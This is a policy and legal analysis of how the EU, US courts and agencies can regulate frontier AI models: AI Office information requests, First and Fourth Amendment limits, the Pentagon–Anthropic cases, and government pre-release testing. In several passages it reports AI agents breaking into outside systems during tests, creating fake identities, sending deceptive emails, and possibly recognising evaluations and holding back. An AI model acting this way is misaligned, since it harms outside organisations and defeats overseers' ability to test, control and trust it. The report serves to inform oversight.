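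The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, which contain the enforcement powers over models. The Omnibus did widen the AI Office's authority over products built on the models. The Office now supervises most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and it can inspect premises and impose periodic penalties in those cases.

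### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that officials wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

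The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and their legal force is less clear than the Act suggests. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer any Article 91 request. But according to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and can fine the company only if it ignores that one too.

By then the AI Office had urgent questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They later handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's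 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On November 6 the Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident can't solve that problem.

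As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no requested measure and no fine for any general-purpose model.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The summer's incidents all happened during tests, which may put them outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no jurisdiction over a failed test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

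For a model that never goes on sale, the lawyers' reading seems better, since breaking into a company's servers does not obviously count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's case is stronger if the company does release the model. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well the company managed those risks. The exemption also does not protect a company that was testing a model it had already released. No court has yet ruled on the question.

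The AI Act may also apply to models that a developer uses only internally. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that a developer places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. A developer that used such a model only in its Paris office would therefore probably have to comply, but it is much less certain that the Act covers a model used only in San Francisco.

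### Staff, speed and access to American models

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Epoch AI's count implies only about 18 models above the EU threshold, so a unit of that size could probably read what the developers send. Running its own tests on several models at once, with full access to each model's weights, would be much harder. The Commission can hire outside experts for that, and the Digital Omnibus calls on it to give the Office adequate staff and money.

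Others want the Office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Uuk reported that in November several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where warranted, market removal and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Virkkunen answers that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow.

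Three months of questions is not slow for a new regulator, and losing a weak first case in court could damage the Office. But METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so a careful inquiry may end after the model in question has left the market. The EU also faces political pressure. Soares reported that Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets.

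Access to American models became a grievance in Europe in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such a model. US and British government testers see some models before release under voluntary agreements, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to rely on Anthropic to offer access. Virkkunen replied that from August companies would have to grant access where the Commission needed it. That is true of models the Act covers, but if a company keeps a model out of Europe altogether, the AI Office may have no right to examine it, even if people elsewhere could use it to attack European computers.

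## What may US governments not require?

If Congress or a state legislature copied the European Union's powers, developers could challenge them under the US Constitution. Few courts have considered laws aimed at AI models, so judges would have to rely on older cases about lawyers' advertisements, film censorship, hotel registers and pesticides. Under those cases, governments have broad power to require factual disclosure and somewhat less power to require tests. Whether governments may require approval before release depends largely on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

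### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. When a law forces someone to speak, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail. The government must show that it has a compelling purpose and that the law goes no further than necessary to achieve it.

Businesses get less protection when they are selling something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make a business state "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Ohio's purpose was to prevent deception, but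 several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also accept purposes such as public health.

Courts have twice refused to apply this easier test, from *Zauderer*, to California laws. One law required clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions elsewhere. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and concerned a controversial subject. The other law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found these requirements probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to give opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to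 enforce them.

S.B. 53 requires developers to publish both facts and judgements. A model's release date and the languages it supports are facts. An assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to an opinion, and a developer could cite *X Corp.* against having to publish it. The state could answer that the assessment concerns a product's safety rather than politics, and that the company chooses its own thresholds. The state's argument seems stronger, but it would not justify a law that made developers call their models dangerous in words chosen by the state.

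xAI is testing these limits in a suit against A.B. 2013, California's training-data law. The law requires a public summary covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

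Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, Reason reports. xAI argued that California was really trying to change what its models say by exposing the data behind them, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. The commercial-speech theory also depends on customers having a use for the information, and xAI argued that consumers don't care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026). Their paper, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defends the law and compares its summaries to an ingredient label.

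xAI put its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. If xAI wins on free speech, S.B. 53 will be in danger too, since a list of data sources is more factual than a risk assessment. For the same reason, a win for California would not make S.B. 53 safe.

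### Is an approval rule a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction and set three conditions for any such scheme:

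- the censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it
- the censor may hold a film back only briefly before the court hears the case
- the court must decide promptly.

If these conditions applied to Larch, the invented company from earlier sections, an agency could delay its model for a short, fixed period to run tests. The agency would then have to allow the release or persuade a judge to block it. It could not keep the model off the market until Larch had proved it safe. Federal officials do that with new drugs, but selling a drug isn't speech.

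Two cases about encryption come closest to answering whether releasing a model is speech. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to post encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program, challenged the rules. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was speech and that the licence was a prior restraint without *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* set no binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers perform tasks, the court said, regulation of it need only pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close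 fit between the rule and that interest.

Model weights are harder to classify than source code. Nobody writes them line by line or can read them as a programmer reads a program, which weakens the comparison with *Junger*. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and developers train models partly to shape their output. Courts haven't settled whether that output is speech, either. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide.

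Publishing weights looks more like publishing a book, whereas a company that runs a hosted model is selling a service. An order to suspend a service seems easier to defend. The constitutional objection to requiring approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which is awkward for lawmakers because they can't recall those models after release.

Danger can sometimes justify even a restraint on publication. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. This was a rare exception, but a model that demonstrably gave strangers a working recipe for a pathogen could justify another.

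If a court treats release as speech, an approval rule based on what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, has a good chance of getting intermediate scrutiny. A rule based on the opinions a model expresses would almost certainly get strict scrutiny. A compulsory test that doesn't delay release isn't a prior restraint, and neither is a disclosure duty.

### Inspections and demands for access

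The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to the police on demand or risk jail. The Court held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand before they face a penalty.

An agency can meet this condition fairly easily by writing to Larch to demand test results or access to the model by a certain date, and letting Larch contest the demand in court first. Judges generally uphold such demands if the agency has authority to investigate, asks for relevant material and describes it clearly enough. Officials who arrived unannounced at Larch's data centre to copy the weights would normally need a warrant. Access powers like the European Commission's could therefore work in the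 United States if Congress authorised them and companies could object first. CAISI, the federal testing body, does not currently have to meet the condition because companies agree to its tests.

The Supreme Court allows surprise inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *Patel* it identified only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Frontier AI has little history of regulation, which counts against adding it to the list. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said an industry's age can't be decisive, because otherwise a new and dangerous one, such as nuclear power, could never qualify. A detailed federal AI law with regular inspections might therefore allow warrantless inspections of frontier developers, though no court has considered this.

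### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars governments from taking private property without compensation, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto gave research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. From 1972 to 1978, federal law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay if it broke that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because a new law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data, and Monsanto chose to seek approval on those terms.

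Lawmakers can reduce the risk by specifying in advance what officials will keep confidential. S.B. 53, for example, allows redactions and exempts incident reports from public-records requests. A demand that Larch give its weights to a government tester should also survive a legal challenge if the tester protects them and uses them only for testing.

Requiring publication is legally riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that permission to sell an ordinary product, such as raisins, isn't a special benefit that a government may exchange for property. A developer could argue that a chatbot is also an ordinary product, unlike a pesticide, so a government may not demand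 property in exchange for permission to sell it.

xAI has made a similar claim against A.B. 2013, so far without success. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found xAI's account of its own data too general. It didn't help xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI's better argument may be about timing. A.B. 2013 covers models that companies released before the law existed, so xAI could not have known the terms when it built them, whereas Monsanto knew them after 1978.

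### Authority from Congress

A federal agency also needs a statute that authorizes what it requires. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

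Presidents have tried to regulate AI under older statutes. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers report large training runs. A duty to report is a modest use of that law. A president who used it to create a licensing system for all frontier models would probably lose in court, because Congress gave no sign that it had such a system in mind. The federal government's use of export controls to take two models offline in June 2026 also raises the question of whether Congress intended the law to be used that way. Congress could remove this objection by passing a statute that creates an approval system, but the speech and search objections would remain.

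### Notice, hearings and retaliation: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to follow fair procedures before it deprives people or companies of something they have a right to, and the First Amendment bars it from punishing them for criticism. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested both rules, and two courts have reached different results.

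US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

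In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the designation. The test weighs what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's reasons for acting without one. Unless there is real urgency, officials must tell the company about the proposed designation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but they did none of this for Anthropic. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon wrongly assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic has no access to models that the Pentagon has installed, and Lin concluded that the company could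 easily have corrected the error if asked.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. The government's justification cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Lin struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, the federal ban and one of the two designations.

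The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then letting it contest the decision. The statute allows officials to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

The courts split partly because they applied different statutes. The statute before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A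 Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

On retaliation, however, the courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a $200 million contract, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). That timeline fits both a contract dispute and retaliation, because Amodei's refusal was also a public statement. The government also told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which makes it harder to argue that the contract term was the only reason. In the Pentagon's favour, the Washington case concerned only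 the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a customer has more freedom to drop a supplier than to organise a boycott.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without reaching the free-speech question. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress wrote the statute to stop sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being labelled security threats. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business.

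On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

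Neither court considered whether the government could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But the same rules would apply to an agency with that power. It could not refuse approval because a developer had criticised it, though the developer would struggle to prove that motive if the law let officials refuse for vague reasons. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine before any hearing, partly because the owner could get a prompt decision afterwards. An emergency order to suspend a model could work the same way if officials had specific evidence of imminent harm. A general appeal to national security might not be enough, at least if other courts follow Lin.

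### How far can a state's rules reach?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or excessively burden that trade. Developers release the same model nationwide, so they might argue that a California law in effect regulates what they release in Texas.

The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The Court upheld the law, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Challengers can still win by showing that a law favours local businesses. In principle, they can also win under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) by showing that the burden on interstate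 trade clearly exceeds the local benefits.

Disclosure laws such as S.B. 53 should easily survive a legal challenge, since they treat all developers alike and writing one report for several states costs little. A compulsory test would probably survive too. A state approval rule is more vulnerable if a company can't practically release a model in 49 states and withhold it in one. California's proposed emergency orders could be more vulnerable still if the state told a company to switch off a model for users everywhere. California could reply that it was regulating servers and staff within its borders, but not if the developer had neither there.

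### Executive Order 14365 and the states

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. It also directed agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with AI laws. Agencies can attach such conditions to grants only if Congress has authorized them to, and the Supreme Court requires the conditions to be clear, related to the grant's purpose and not coercive.

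The order doesn't cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't create such a law by announcing a policy. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that a state law must be identified and referred to the Justice Department, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it. S.B. 53 still binds developers until a court does so.

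Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in January 2026. It can argue that a state law is unconstitutional, restricts interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The commerce argument is weak against a disclosure law after *National Pork Producers*. The conflict argument requires an existing federal law that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.

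In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the executive order had singled out this law, but the department did not immediately say whether the suit was part of the task force's work. Developers can infer little about S.B. 53 from the case, because the Colorado law regulates a different subject in a different way.

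Congress could override state frontier AI laws. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it can regulate companies or give them a right to be free of state rules, but it can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. A federal statute that set national duties for developers and barred states from adding others would likely be constitutional.

### Where each instrument stands

In the table, "settled" means that Supreme Court precedent gives a fairly clear answer, "contested" means that judges have disagreed or a relevant case is pending, and "untested" means that no court has ruled on a closely similar question about AI.

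| Instrument | Speech | Search and property | Notice and hearing | Which government may act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public disclosure | Settled for plain facts about a product; contested for training data and risk judgements | Contested where publication would reveal trade secrets | Settled: a general law needs no hearing for each company | Settled: Congress may, and so may states unless federal law displaces theirs |
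| Confidential report to officials | Untested for risk judgements | Settled if the law states the terms of confidentiality in advance | Settled, as for public disclosure | Settled, as for public disclosure |
| Mandatory test | Untested; easier to defend if release need not wait | Settled that a company may contest a demand before penalties; untested whether AI is "closely regulated" | Settled: a company must have a way to contest a penalty | Settled that an agency needs a statute; untested for states |
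| Approval before release | Untested for models; earlier courts left the status of code unsettled | As for a mandatory test | Settled: a refused company must have a fair chance to respond | Settled that federal licensing needs clear authority from Congress; untested for states |
| Emergency order | Untested, and harder to defend for open weights | Untested | Settled that real urgency can justify acting first; contested how much proof that takes | Untested if a state's order affects users elsewhere |
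| Exclusion from federal contracts | Contested in the two Anthropic cases | Not the main issue | Contested in the same cases | Settled that Congress may authorise it; contested how far the present statutes go |

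## What happens when a model is tested before release?

In the United States and Britain, government scientists test many frontier models before release, but only because the developers agree. No U.S. federal statute requires a company to submit an unreleased model for testing, wait for the results or act on them.

### Access, tests and time

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI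 models*. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements and the main proposals for its future use the old name.

CAISI looks mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers learn little about what a model can do with pathogens if it refuses every question about them, and someone who stole the weights might be able to train the model to stop refusing. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some tests can take place in classified facilities. The May announcement didn't specify how long testers get with a model or mention any power to delay a release.

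The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building a testing team since November 2023, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes. Its US counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Developers also bring in private evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators never see the live systems in which a developer runs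 its own models, so they can't easily judge whether the company's internal safeguards work. On-site evaluation is common in the nuclear industry, and Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### What a test can establish

On December 1, AISI published the results of a test in which three OpenAI models tried to take control of a simulated company's research systems. AISI had built the company's network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

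The test is good evidence that the newer models can break into a well-protected network without human help, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. But AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

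For the same reason, a failed attempt proves less than a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break in with the tools and budget it had, but a determined attacker might get it to do more. A reassuring result can also go out of date within months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and can do damage at any of them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

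Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its operators, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised that the network was fake. But a poor score is less reassuring if the model may have held back.

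Testing can itself cause harm. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The models created fake identities on the coding site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and it is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the three break-ins the company disclosed in July happened because an outside firm's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. A government that required more testing would therefore also need to set security standards for testers.

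### What METR could check at Anthropic

Some outside reviewers examine a company's argument that its models are safe, rather than testing the models themselves. METR did this twice with Anthropic's August risk report.

The first review covered the risk of misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't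 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so if they are right, the report becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

METR had much more access for the second review, published on November 5, which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive private data and let METR interview its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for this danger. The two reviews covered different risks, so the more worrying finding in November doesn't prove that better access led to it. But the October reviewers had no way to check the report against Anthropic's own data.

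Readers of the November review can't check much of it either. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the full review, but a weaker one against showing it to a regulator.

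### What follows a bad result

If CAISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer, but the developer decides what to change. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. In June, officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, but that power didn't come from the testing agreement.

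The best evidence on how companies respond to evaluation findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). The paper covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or model change that the company linked to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

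Companies probably do more than these figures show. A company may fix a fault quietly, especially if the evaluator reported it in confidence or if an announcement would point attackers to the weakness. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, and no general rule requires the company to report back to the evaluator.

The public has also been learning less about the government's own results. In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research,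 the Associated Press reported.

### Executive Order 14409

In early May, the Trump administration seemed to be moving toward compulsory review. It considered making the Pentagon test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted reports that an executive order, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, might require a review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, in which regulators must find a new drug safe and effective before a company can sell it. The White House abandoned its May draft, and the order Trump signed on June 2 makes review voluntary.

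Executive Order 14409 deals with frontier models in its third section. As printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the section has three parts:

- Section 3(a) tells agencies to create a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.
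- Section 3(b) tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.
- Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models.

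The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Suppose Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, plans to give its new model to a trusted partner, a bank, on July 1, 2027. Larch could ask the government in May whether the model is covered and offer access from June 1. It could also offer access for only a week, or not take part. The order would let Larch go ahead whatever officials found.

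The White House and Anthropic had already disagreed over trusted partners. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. The order gives officials a formal role in choosing partners but no power to veto them.

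Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The administration could therefore use export controls against Anthropic in the same month without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

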